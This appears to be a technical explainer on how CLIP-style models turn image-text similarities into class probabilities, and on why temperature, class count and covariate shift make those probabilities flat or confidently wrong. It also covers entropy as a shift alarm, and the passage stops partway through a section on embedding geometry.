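# Overconfident and Near-Uniform Predictions of CLIP-Style Models Under Covariate Shift, and Entropy as a Sign of Shift

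## How CLIP produces class probabilities, and how shift, calibration and entropy are defined

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model of images and text that OpenAI released in 2021. It has two neural networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings share the same space, so a program can compare a picture directly with a phrase. The term "CLIP-style model" also covers the many later models with this design. Such a model isn't trained to sort pictures into one particular set of categories, but a user can turn it into a classifier by writing down the category names. It then gives a probability for each name.

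People act on those probabilities. A factory, for example, might accept the confident answers and send the rest to an inspector. When the images change in style, quality or source but the categories stay the same, the probabilities can become almost equal across the categories or stay high for a wrong one. Entropy measures how close to equal the probabilities are. It is easy to compute and needs no correct labels, which makes it appealing as an alarm for changed images. Whether the alarm works depends on what "changed" means, and the literature uses several terms for that rather loosely.

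### From captions to class probabilities

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to predict which caption goes with which image. For each batch of N pairs, CLIP computes the similarity of every image to every caption, giving N² similarities, N of them for true pairs. For each image, it converts the N similarities into probabilities over the captions, and the training loss is small when the true caption has most of the probability. It does the same for each caption over the images. Reducing this loss over many batches pulls the embeddings of true pairs together and pushes the others apart.

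"Contrastive" refers to this comparison within the batch. The similarity of a dog photograph to the words "a dog" only has to be higher than that of the alternatives in the batch, and the loss sets no target value for it.

Classification reuses the same machinery, with class names in place of captions. The result is a zero-shot classifier, "zero-shot" because it has seen no labelled examples of the task. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, set the steps out compactly:

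1. The user writes a prompt for each of K classes, such as "a photo of a dog".
2. The text encoder turns prompt k into an embedding $t_k$, and the image encoder turns the image into an embedding $v$. Both get rescaled to length one.
3. The product $v^\top t_k$ is the cosine similarity of image and prompt: 1 if the two embeddings point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles.
4. Dividing each similarity by the temperature τ gives the logits. In CLIP τ is about 0.01, a value learned in pretraining.
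5. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(v^\top t_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(v^\top t_j/\tau)}$$

The K numbers $p_1, \dots, p_K$ are the posterior for that image. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and that probability is the classifier's confidence.

Suppose the classes are dog, cat and horse, and a photograph has cosine similarities of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 to the three prompts. Dividing by τ = 0.01 gives logits of 26, 24 and 22, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Because τ is so small, a difference of 0.02 in similarity becomes a ratio of more than seven to one in probability.

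If the same classifier is given a photograph of a bicycle, its similarities might be 0.19, 0.16 and 0.17, all lower than the lowest similarity for the dog photograph. The softmax uses only the differences between logits, so it gives "dog" a probability of 0.84 even though every match is poor. The probabilities sum to one whatever the image contains, because they are conditional on the image showing one of the K classes. *Any-Shift Prompting for Generalization over Distributions* (Xiao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) makes this condition explicit by writing the posterior as $p(y \mid x, \mathcal{Y})$, where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the list of classes.

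Changing the list of labels can therefore change the same model's prediction for the same image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports an example in which CLIP classified photographs of faces using a list that included crime-related and animal categories. Adding the label "child" sharply reduced the number of young people placed in those categories, because it fit their photographs better.

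### What has shifted, and relative to what

Three kinds of shift can affect a wildlife camera connected to a zero-shot classifier with the classes fox, deer and badger. Covariate shift occurs when the camera switches to grainy infrared at night, because the pictures look different but the correct label for a fox is still "fox". Semantic shift occurs when a stray dog walks past, because none of the classes is right for it. Label shift is a change in how common the classes are, such as when deer come by far more often in autumn than in spring, though each deer looks much as before.

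Xiao and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images, p(x), while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while p(x|y), the distribution of images within each class, stays the same. They treat unknown classes as an extreme case of label shift, in which a class's probability rises from zero. In practice, a classifier can still choose the correct label when a known class such as deer becomes more common, but not when an image shows a class missing from its label list, such as dog.

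Real shifts also combine different kinds of change. Badgers are mostly nocturnal, so the infrared pictures differ from the daytime ones in both image quality and the share of badgers. If badgers are the hardest class for the model, average entropy will rise at night partly because more of the pictures show badgers.

"Out-of-distribution" causes even more confusion because researchers use it in two senses. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, counts a car among animal photographs as out-of-distribution but a blurry dog as in-distribution, since "dog" is one of the listed classes and the model should recognise it. Robustness researchers routinely call the blurry dog out-of-distribution too. A detector that flags the blurry dog has made a mistake under OpenOOD's definition, but the same flag is correct for someone checking whether the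 camera lens has fogged up. Good performance at detecting unlisted classes is therefore no evidence that a detector can detect covariate shift.

All of these definitions compare a source distribution with a target distribution. A conventional classifier's training set is known, but outsiders know little about what is in CLIP's vast pretraining data. Han, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label Shift Aware Adaptation*, call the source distribution unknown and suggest that data from so many sources may already cover the target images, which would leave label shift as the main problem. Nobody can check this conjecture while the source distribution is unknown.

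Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) found in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that pretraining on about a billion Instagram images could help a classifier recognize drawings and toys. They pointed out that Instagram contains such renditions, while the standard photographic training set excludes them, so these images were hardly new to the Instagram model. By contrast, the CLIP researchers found almost no images resembling handwritten digits in CLIP's pretraining data and regarded the digits as truly out-of-distribution.

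So "shifted", for a CLIP-style model, has to mean shifted relative to a reference set that somebody has chosen. The usual choice is the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that served for years as the standard test of image classifiers. Five variants supply most of the shifted images:

- **ImageNet-V2**: 10,000 new photographs that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.
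- **ImageNet-A**: 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because a standard classifier, ResNet-50, got them wrong.
- **ImageNet-R**: 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions in 200 classes, from Hendrycks and colleagues in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.
- **ImageNet-Sketch**: 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019).
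- **ImageNet-C**: validation photographs to which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity.

These sets differ in the kind of shift they contain. ImageNet-V2 looks like ordinary ImageNet, yet models of the time lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it. Recht and colleagues could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, so the shift is mostly that the images are harder. ImageNet-R's images are visibly different in style, and ResNet-50's error rate rises from 7.9% on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes to 63.9% on ImageNet-R.

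ImageNet-A excludes any image that the ResNet-50 models used for filtering classified correctly or gave more than 15% probability for the right class. Of 81,413 dragonfly images, 80 remained after this and the later rounds of selection. ResNet-50 therefore fails on the set by design, while CLIP's results depend on how far it shares ResNet-50's weaknesses. Unlike the other four sets, ImageNet-C has a clean version of every corrupted image, so any difference between the two posteriors must come from the corruption. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have only 200 classes, which matters when comparing their entropies with those of a 1,000-class set, because the number of classes affects how flat a posterior can be.

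### Entropy, calibration and ranking

Entropy measures how spread out a posterior is:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes have an equal share. With natural logarithms the maximum is about 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Dividing by it gives the normalised entropy, H/log K, which always lies between 0 and 1. The dog photograph above, with probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, has an entropy of 0.44 and a normalised entropy of 0.40. (The divergence of a posterior from the uniform distribution is log K − H, so for a fixed class list it carries the same information upside down.)

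The entropy of a model's prediction for a single image can be computed without knowing what the image shows, whereas calibration is a property of a set of predictions and requires correct labels to measure. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration by example: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. A classifier is overconfident if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are.

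The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, 100 predictions might be split into two bins. The lower bin, for confidences up to 0.5, has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.35. Of these, 10 are correct, so the accuracy is 0.25 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. The upper bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.90. Of these, 45 are correct, so the accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.13, or 13%.

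Both bins in this example are overconfident, but one cannot tell that from the ECE alone. If 18 of the 40 predictions in the lower bin had been correct, its accuracy would have been 0.45 and the bin would have been underconfident by 0.10, but the ECE would still have been 0.13. One has to look at confidence and accuracy separately to know the direction of the error.

A nearly uniform posterior is underconfident only if the classifier is right more often than its probabilities imply. Suppose that a classifier with ten classes gives its top class a probability of 0.12 on every image in a blurry set. If it is right 12% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, and its high entropy accurately reflects how poorly it can classify those images. If it were right 60% of the time, for example, it would be underconfident.

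Real CLIP models come close to the calibrated case. On a set of aircraft photographs, Liang and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of 23.85% and an ECE of 5.53%. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so the model's average confidence was also low, between about 18% and 29%.

Calibration measures how accurate a model's probabilities are, whereas an alarm for shift only needs to score shifted images higher than ordinary ones. The standard measure of this ordering is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of shifted images that the alarm correctly flags against the share of ordinary images that it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the area under the curve is the probability that a random shifted image scores higher than a random ordinary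 one, with ties counting as one half. For example, if two shifted images have normalised entropies of 0.7 and 0.3, and three ordinary ones have 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, then five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the shifted images tend to have lower entropy, as they will if the shift makes a model more confident.

How well entropy performs as a detector depends on which images count as positives. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) separates two tasks, detecting images that a classifier gets wrong and detecting images that come from a different distribution. Entropy could work well for the first task and badly for the second, for instance if a model classified sketches as accurately and confidently as photographs, and its few errors on both had high entropy.

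A high AUROC also does not guarantee a usable alarm, because AUROC does not depend on how rare the shifted images are. If 10 images in 1,000 are shifted, and the threshold is set so that the alarm catches 80% of them and flags 10% of the ordinary ones, it will go off 107 times. Of those alarms, 99 will be false.

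## Why the temperature and the number of classes decide how flat the probabilities are

The cosine similarities between one image and a list of class prompts tend to fall within a narrow band. The temperature τ and the number of classes K determine whether the small differences within that band produce a confident posterior or a nearly uniform one.

### Why the similarities are so close together

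CLIP's image embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, forming a narrow cone, and its text embeddings form a separate narrow cone. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this on 5,000 captioned photographs. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions, whereas random directions would average zero. The centres of the image and text embeddings were 0.82 apart. Together these figures put the average similarity of an image to a random caption at about (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²)/2 = 0.15. On average, then, a photograph is much closer to an unrelated photograph than to an unrelated caption.

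Researchers call this separation the modality gap, and it exists before any training. A network with random weights maps almost every input to nearly the same direction (the average similarity was 0.99 for a random ResNet, a common type of image network), and a second network with different random weights has a different direction. Contrastive training then keeps the cones apart if the temperature is low. *Mind the Gap* moved the two sets of embeddings towards each other and found that CLIP's loss rose at τ = 0.01, but at higher temperatures closing the gap began to lower it. The paper also trained a model that started with its cones lined up, and the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) found a gap at the end of training even in a simulation without the other suspected causes, and attributes it to contrastive training.

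The text cone and the number of dimensions do more than the modality gap to explain why the similarities are close together. The gap explains why they are low, but moving every prompt further from the image by the same amount lowers all K similarities equally and leaves the posterior unchanged. The difference between two classes' similarities is $v^\top(t_j - t_k)$, the component of the difference between the prompt embeddings along the image's direction. "A photo of a fox" and "a photo of a badger" share most of their words. If their similarity to each other is 0.9, for instance, their embeddings are only 0.45 apart. In 512 dimensions, an image embedding in an unrelated direction would typically have similarities to the two prompts that differ by 1/√512 of that distance, or about 0.02.

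Training brings an image's direction closer to that of the right prompt, so that class stands out, but the other classes still get much the same similarity. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, attribute this to contrastive training at a low temperature, which spreads embeddings over a high-dimensional sphere, where evenly spread points are almost equally far from one another. The researchers found nearly equal similarities across the prompts for images whose class was missing from the list. For images of listed classes, the top similarity stood further above the average, though its lead could be small when the list was long.

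In practice, CLIP's image embeddings vary far more in some directions than in others. Tamang, Forouzandeh and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance-Aware Scoring*, found that on four ImageNet variants a single direction accounted for 56% to 65% of the variance of the 512-dimensional embeddings, and fewer than 20 directions for about 80%. Some of this may reflect the axis of the image cone, since their method measures variation around zero rather than around the average image. But if images do vary in so few directions, prompts that differ mainly in other directions will get almost equal similarities. The similarities may fall in an even narrower band in specialised fields. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports a markedly stronger cone effect on medical data, where both images and texts are less varied.

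### From a similarity gap to a probability

Suppose that the top class has similarity s and that the other K − 1 classes tie at s − Δ, where Δ is the similarity gap. The softmax gives the top class a probability of

$$p = \frac{e^{s/\tau}}{e^{s/\tau} + (K-1)\,e^{(s-\Delta)/\tau}} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}}$$

The second form comes from dividing numerator and denominator by $e^{s/\tau}$, which removes s. The odds of the top class against all the others together are $e^{\Delta/\tau}$ to K − 1. They are even, and p is one half, when

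$$\Delta = \tau \ln(K-1)$$

At τ = 0.01 that gap is 0.022 for ten classes and 0.069 for a thousand. A few worked cases, with the normalised entropy of each posterior, show how much the outcome varies:

| Classes (K) | Temperature (τ) | Gap (Δ) | Top probability | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.999 |
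| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.0011 | 1.000 |

At a temperature of 0.01, a similarity gap of 0.05 between the top class and every other class makes the top class $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as each of the others. With ten classes, its probability is 148/(148 + 9), or about 0.94. With a thousand classes, its probability falls to 148/(148 + 999), or about 0.13, because the other 999 classes together outweigh it.

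The first and last rows have the same similarities and the same number of classes. Raising τ from 0.01 to 1 takes the top probability from 0.96 to 0.0011, barely above the 0.001 that a uniform distribution would give. The predicted class is the same in both rows. (Some methods for detecting unfamiliar images use τ = 1 on purpose.)

At τ = 0.01 the change from flat to confident is also abrupt. With a thousand classes, p rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the gap goes from 0.047 to 0.091. A change in the images might move the gap by 0.04 or 0.05, which can be enough to make a flat posterior confident or a confident one flat. Each tenfold increase in the number of classes raises the gap needed for a given confidence by about 0.023.

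The formula still gives limits on p when the other classes are not tied. If Δ is the lead over the runner-up, p is at least the value in the formula, because the remaining classes are no closer than the runner-up. If Δ is the lead over the average of the other classes, p is at most that value, because a few close rivals gain more probability than the distant ones lose. Suppose a photograph of a terrier has 99 dog breeds 0.06 behind the top class and 900 other classes 0.12 behind. The two limits are 0.29 and 0.99, and the actual top probability is 0.80. Almost all the remaining probability goes to the 99 dog breeds, so removing the 900 distant classes would have hardly any effect. The number of close rivals matters more than the length of the list, so a list of a thousand very different objects can give a sharper posterior than a list of a hundred aircraft models.

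### How CLIP learns its temperature

Training adjusts τ along with the weights of the two encoders. As *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes, the trained parameter is the logarithm of the logit scale, 1/τ. It starts at the equivalent of τ = 0.07, and a cap keeps the scale from exceeding 100, because training became unstable without one. (Notation varies: Seol, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models*, write τ for that logarithm, so their logits are similarities multiplied by exp(τ).)

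The half-probability formula shows why τ falls during training. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each training step is like a classification task with 32,768 classes and one example of each. At τ = 0.07, the true caption would need a lead of 0.73 over the others to get half the probability. Embeddings in two separate cones are unlikely to reach such a lead, and reducing τ is an easier way to lower the loss. At τ = 0.01, a lead of 0.10 is enough. CLIP's final τ was 0.01, the minimum allowed, so training would probably have taken it lower without that limit.

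A low temperature also leaves little incentive in the loss to widen the gap. The loss for one image is −ln p, and its slope with respect to Δ is −(1 − p)/τ, which is close to zero once p is close to one. At τ = 0.01, this happens while the gap is still small. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) tested the effect by training models at fixed temperatures of 0.07 and 0.01, and found that the similarities of matched pairs exceeded those of mismatched pairs by less at 0.01. The narrow band and the low temperature thus arise together, and one cannot judge whether a gap of 0.05 is large without knowing the τ used in training.

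Not every model reaches the cap. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) lists final logit scales from 57 to 92 for 60 models trained on two much smaller collections of captioned images. With a lead of 0.05 over 999 tied rivals, the top class would have a probability of 0.09 at a scale of 92 and 0.017 at a scale of 57. Dropout and stronger weight decay, which discourage overfitting, lowered the scale of one pair of encoders from about 90 to between 80 and 82. The learned temperature seems to depend partly on how closely a model fits its training pairs, which has no obvious connection to the classes a user chooses.

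Training sets τ, a single number, by its average effect over batches of captions. Most of the wrong captions in a random batch describe something unrelated to the image, whereas a class list may consist entirely of aircraft. The CLIP researchers also noted that the text paired with an image is usually a full sentence rather than a single word, and they raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points by putting each class name into "A photo of a {label}." The training loss does not compare the probability of "fox" on a list of three animals with how often the animal is a fox.

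*InfCLIP* (2026), a method for choosing training data, gives an example of the mismatch. It compares image-caption pairs with a representative of each ImageNet class. Its developers found that pretrained CLIP often made the softmax too sharp for this purpose, so too few comparisons contributed, and they raised the temperature for scoring without changing the model. In other uses the softmax may be too flat instead, and only labelled data can show whether a particular class list needs a higher or lower τ.

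### What a logit estimates

There is nevertheless a sense in which the learned scale is the right one. Consider an image i and N captions, one of which belongs to the image while the others come from elsewhere. The true caption is a draw from p(t|i), the distribution of texts that accompany this image, and each of the others is a draw from p(t), the distribution of texts overall. If caption j is the true one, the probability of seeing this set of captions is p(t_j|i) times the product of p(t) over the rest. Dividing by the product of p(t) over all N captions, which is the same whatever j is, leaves

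$$P(j \text{ is the true caption}) = \frac{r_j}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k}, \qquad r_j = \frac{p(t_j \mid i)}{p(t_j)}$$

The density ratio r_j is how many times more likely text j is with this image than in general. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, point out that CLIP's softmax has the same form, with the exponentiated logit in place of r_j. The loss is therefore lowest when

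$$\frac{v^\top t_j}{\tau} = \log r_j + c$$

where c is the same for every text and cancels in the softmax. A model at this optimum whose top logit is 5 above another has found the first text's ratio to be 148 times the second's.

This gives the softmax over class names a definite meaning. The probability that prompt k is the text that goes with the image, given that one of the K prompts is, would be $r_k\,p(t_k)$ divided by the sum of that product over all classes. The softmax leaves out $p(t_k)$, which is equivalent to assuming that all classes are equally common. Suppose $r_k$ is twice as large for fox as for deer in a blurred night picture, and deer appear nine times as often as foxes at that camera. The softmax gives fox a probability of 0.67, but with the true frequencies the probability should be 2/(2 + 9), or 0.18.

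A top probability of 0.13 over a thousand classes can then be correct, because that is the probability of a class that the evidence favors by 148 to 1 over each of 999 equally likely alternatives. In this ideal case, changing the number of classes does not upset calibration, because the evidence in each logit stays the same and the softmax weighs it against however many alternatives there are. Changing the temperature does upset calibration, because using τ = 1 instead of 0.01 raises every ratio to the power 1/100, so a ratio of 22,000 becomes 1.1. The resulting posterior no longer reflects the evidence, although it may still be useful as a score.

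The ratio reflects what people write next to pictures, which is only loosely related to what the pictures contain. "A photo of a dog" is true of a photograph of a dachshund, but the dog's owner may well have written "dachshund". If both labels are on the list, the model divides the probability between them.

Real models also fall short of the optimum by an unknown amount. A toy experiment in the supplement to *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* used 8 or 16 artificial labels and synthetic "images" with known ratios. Small encoders trained with CLIP's loss recovered these ratios with an R² of at least 0.99 in every setting, where 1 is a perfect match. This confirms the derivation for an easy case with plenty of data and few texts. On real photographs, Uchiyama and colleagues used CLIP's ratios for prompts such as "A photo of pets" to weight the training images of a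 new model. Midway through training, this model was 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate on pet breeds than one trained without weights. However, they had to lower the logit scale from almost 100 to 10 to avoid numerical overflow, so the result supports the order of the ratios more than their size, which affects confidence.

Training on a finite dataset can also make the logits exaggerate the evidence. The derivation assumes that the model sees the full distribution of images and texts, in which many captions would suit the same picture. If the model gives every training image a higher similarity to its own caption than to any other, a larger logit scale always lowers the loss, so no finite scale is best. CLIP's cap on the scale limits the exaggeration, but it was set to keep training stable, not to match the true ratios.

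### SigLIP, and whether its probabilities are flatter

SigLIP, a family of models from Google, has the same two encoders as CLIP but a different loss. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) treats every image-text pair in a batch as a separate yes-or-no question. The score of a pair is its cosine similarity times a learned scale, plus a learned bias. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this score into the probability that the image and text belong together. At the start of training, the scale is 10 and the bias is −10.

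The bias b is there because nearly all pairs are mismatches, about 8,000 for each match in a batch of 8,000. With b = −10, a pair with zero similarity starts at a probability of 0.000045, which is close to the actual fraction of pairs that match. With b = 0, it starts at 0.5, and the first steps of training overcorrect. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 63.0% with b = −10 and 61.7% with b = 0.

SigLIP scores each class independently, so its scores need not add up to one. A photograph of a bicycle can get low scores for dog, cat and horse at the same time, which is impossible with CLIP's softmax over those three classes. When people use SigLIP as a classifier, though, they usually put its scores through a softmax over the class list, as *BiCLIP* (2026) describes. The bias then cancels, and the gaps, the temperature and the number of classes determine the probabilities as before.

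Tang and Jacob (2025), in *Language as a Label*, state that SigLIP gives flatter scores than CLIP on a closed list, with a smaller lead for the top class. They attribute this to CLIP's softmax loss, which makes the texts compete for probability during training, while SigLIP's sigmoid loss does not. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. They tested 285 photographs of people sitting, standing, or walking or running, and SigLIP got 36.5% right with the simplest prompts, when guessing would get about a third. A model that can barely distinguish the postures would probably have small leads with either loss.

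There is also no strong theoretical reason to expect flatter scores. The supplement to *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* shows that the optimal scores for the sigmoid loss are also log density ratios plus a constant. It is less certain how close training gets to these scores. In the toy experiment, SigLIP's R² ranged from 0.09 to 0.99, making it far less reliable than CLIP's. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) proves that a trainable temperature and bias can drive the sigmoid loss to zero for a wide class of arrangements of embeddings, so the loss alone does not determine how large SigLIP's similarity gaps will be.

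A much larger comparison suggests the opposite. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, ran three models of the same size on ImageNet's validation photographs: OpenAI's CLIP, SigLIP with a softmax, and OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP trained on other data. Mean entropy was 1.27 for CLIP and 0.69 and 0.73 for the other two, out of a possible 6.9. They also had each model list its most probable classes until the list was long enough to include the right one about 90% of the time. CLIP's lists averaged 11.5 classes, OpenCLIP's 5.5 and SigLIP's 5.0. CLIP's lists were still more than twice as long as the others' when they kept only the images that each model classified correctly, so its lower accuracy does not explain the difference.

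OpenCLIP trains with the same kind of softmax loss as CLIP, yet its posteriors are about as sharp as SigLIP's, so the loss can't be the main reason CLIP's are flatter. The three models learned from different image collections, which seems a likelier cause, though the comparison cannot isolate it. CLIP and OpenCLIP normally average 80 prompts per class, and replacing these with a single prompt also made their posteriors flatter at the same temperature.

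Part of SigLIP's reputation for flatness may come from treating its raw sigmoid scores as a posterior. When Sharma and Dutta built the same lists from the raw scores, the average length was 568 classes, compared with 4.95 when they used a softmax over the same logits. The procedure adds up probabilities from the top of the list, but a sum of raw scores is not a probability.

SigLIP's sharper posteriors also do not appear to have made it badly calibrated. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) measured the zero-shot ECE of a base-size SigLIP and a larger OpenCLIP model on seven datasets. SigLIP had the lower ECE on six, and on the seventh its ECE was 12.7%, compared with 10.7% for OpenCLIP.

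## How a change in the images can flatten the probabilities or make them confidently wrong

Once a user has chosen a model and a class list, the prompt embeddings, the temperature and the number of classes are fixed, so a change in the images can alter the posterior only by moving the image embedding. The features that identify the object get weaker in the embedding, which flattens the posterior. The style or quality of the image also adds its own component to the embedding, which can make the posterior confidently wrong.

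### Shrinkage and offset

Let c be the embedding of an ordinary photograph, and suppose that a shifted picture of the same object has the embedding

$$v = (1-\lambda)\,c + b$$

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the content that the shift removes. The vector b is the domain part, meaning whatever the blur, the pencil lines or the satellite viewpoint adds. The difference between the logits of classes j and k is then

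$$\ell_j - \ell_k = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,c^\top(t_j - t_k)}{\tau} + \frac{b^\top(t_j - t_k)}{\tau}$$

The first term is the original difference at a temperature of τ/(1−λ). If the shift removes half of the content, the effective temperature doubles, from 0.01 to 0.02. The second term does not depend on the object. If b is the same for every image with a given shift, this term gives each class a fixed advantage or handicap relative to the others.

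An illustrative example has 1,000 classes, τ = 0.01, and a similarity of zero for every class not mentioned:

| Image | True class | One wrong class | Top probability | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 0.08 | 0 | 0.75 (right) | 0.33 |
| Content halved | 0.04 | 0 | 0.05 (right) | 0.98 |
| Content halved, wrong class lifted | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.28 (wrong) | 0.79 |
| Content halved, wrong class lifted further | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.74 (wrong) | 0.34 |

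The first and last rows have almost the same entropy, but only one of the predictions is right. In the second row, the posterior is nearly flat, yet the top class is still correct. Shrinkage alone can't change the predicted class, because it multiplies all the differences by the same positive number, so any loss of accuracy has to come from b. But shrinkage makes the prediction more sensitive to b. Once the true class's lead has halved, an offset of 0.04 is enough to change the prediction, whereas for the ordinary photograph it would take 0.08.

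We can always write a shifted embedding in this form, so the split explains something only if b is about the same across images with the same shift. If b varies from image to image, it acts like noise, and no fixed correction will remove it.

### How far the embeddings move

Artificial corruptions are the easiest case to measure, because every corrupted image has a clean original. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) applied ten kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs and compared the CLIP ViT-B/16 image embeddings before and after. At the harshest severity, the cosine similarity between an image and its corrupted copy averaged 0.72, ranging from 0.59 to 0.81 across the kinds of corruption. If b is defined as the part at right angles to c, the cosine equals 1−λ, so these corruptions removed between 19% and 41% of the original embedding.

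Zhang and colleagues overstate the similarity when they describe the direction of the embedding as largely preserved, because even unrelated photographs have similar embeddings. Their average cosine similarity was 0.47 in the measurements that revealed CLIP's narrow cones, though those used a different set of photographs. If the part of the embedding that all photographs share had stayed the same, an average of 0.72 would mean that only about half of the rest survived: (0.72 − 0.47)/(1 − 0.47) = 0.47. This rough estimate suggests that the halving in the example is realistic for severe corruption.

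A vector b of this size can raise one class's similarity score above the others' without resembling any class. A cosine of 0.72 implies that b has a length of about 0.69. Suppose that b points in an unrelated direction in 512 dimensions and that the prompts have an average similarity of 0.75 to one another. The similarity of b to the prompts would then vary with a standard deviation of about 0.015. Among 1,000 classes, the one that gained the most would gain about 0.05 more than the average, which exceeds the true class's remaining lead of 0.04 in the example.

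The shrinkage follows partly from the rescaling of every embedding to length one. If a corruption left the content features intact but added a b of equal length at right angles to them, rescaling would multiply the content by 1/√2, or 0.71. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, build a theorem on this effect. In their simplified model there are two equally common classes, and an image has class features of squared length $\|\mu\|^2$, irrelevant features such as background of squared length $d_{irr}$, a systematic shift δ and random noise. The severity s multiplies the last two. After rescaling, the variance between the classes approaches

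$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + d_{irr} + s^2\left(\|\delta\|^2 + d_{noise}\right)}$$

The numerator stays the same as severity increases, but the denominator grows, so the classes move closer together. The theorem covers only this shrinkage. Because it contains no text embeddings, it does not determine which class δ would favor.

Bao and colleagues then measured the variance on CIFAR-100-C, a set of small corrupted photographs in 100 classes. Over 76 settings (15 corruptions at five severities, plus the clean images), the variance between classes correlated with accuracy at 0.98. The variance within classes also fell as severity increased, and so did the total. For embeddings of length one in balanced classes, the total variance is one minus the squared length of the average embedding. A falling total therefore means that the embeddings have become more alike, as they would if each corruption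 added nearly the same b to all of them. Independent noise in each image would not make the embeddings more alike.

Natural changes of style look different. Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025), in *Uniformity First*, measured how evenly a set of embeddings spreads over the sphere, using a loss that rises as the embeddings bunch together. For an OpenCLIP model it was 0.51 on ImageNet, 0.50 on the paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet-R, 0.72 on average for corrupted images and 0.86 for Gaussian noise. They also measured the distance between the image embeddings and the text embeddings. It was 1.29 on ImageNet, 1.35 on ImageNet-R and 1.30 for Gaussian noise. So the renditions drifted further from the text but stayed spread out, whereas the noisy images bunched together at almost the original distance. The model classified 74% of the renditions correctly and only 6% of the noisy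 images, which suggests that drifting away from the text does little harm by itself. (ImageNet-R has a shorter class list, which affects both its accuracy and its distance from the text.)

### Why some classes gain

A direction that all the images share can still favor some classes over others. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) splits each embedding into its coordinate along one dominant direction u and a remainder at right angles to it. The similarity splits in the same way:

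$$v^\top t_k = v_\perp^\top t_{k\perp} + (v^\top u)(t_k^\top u)$$

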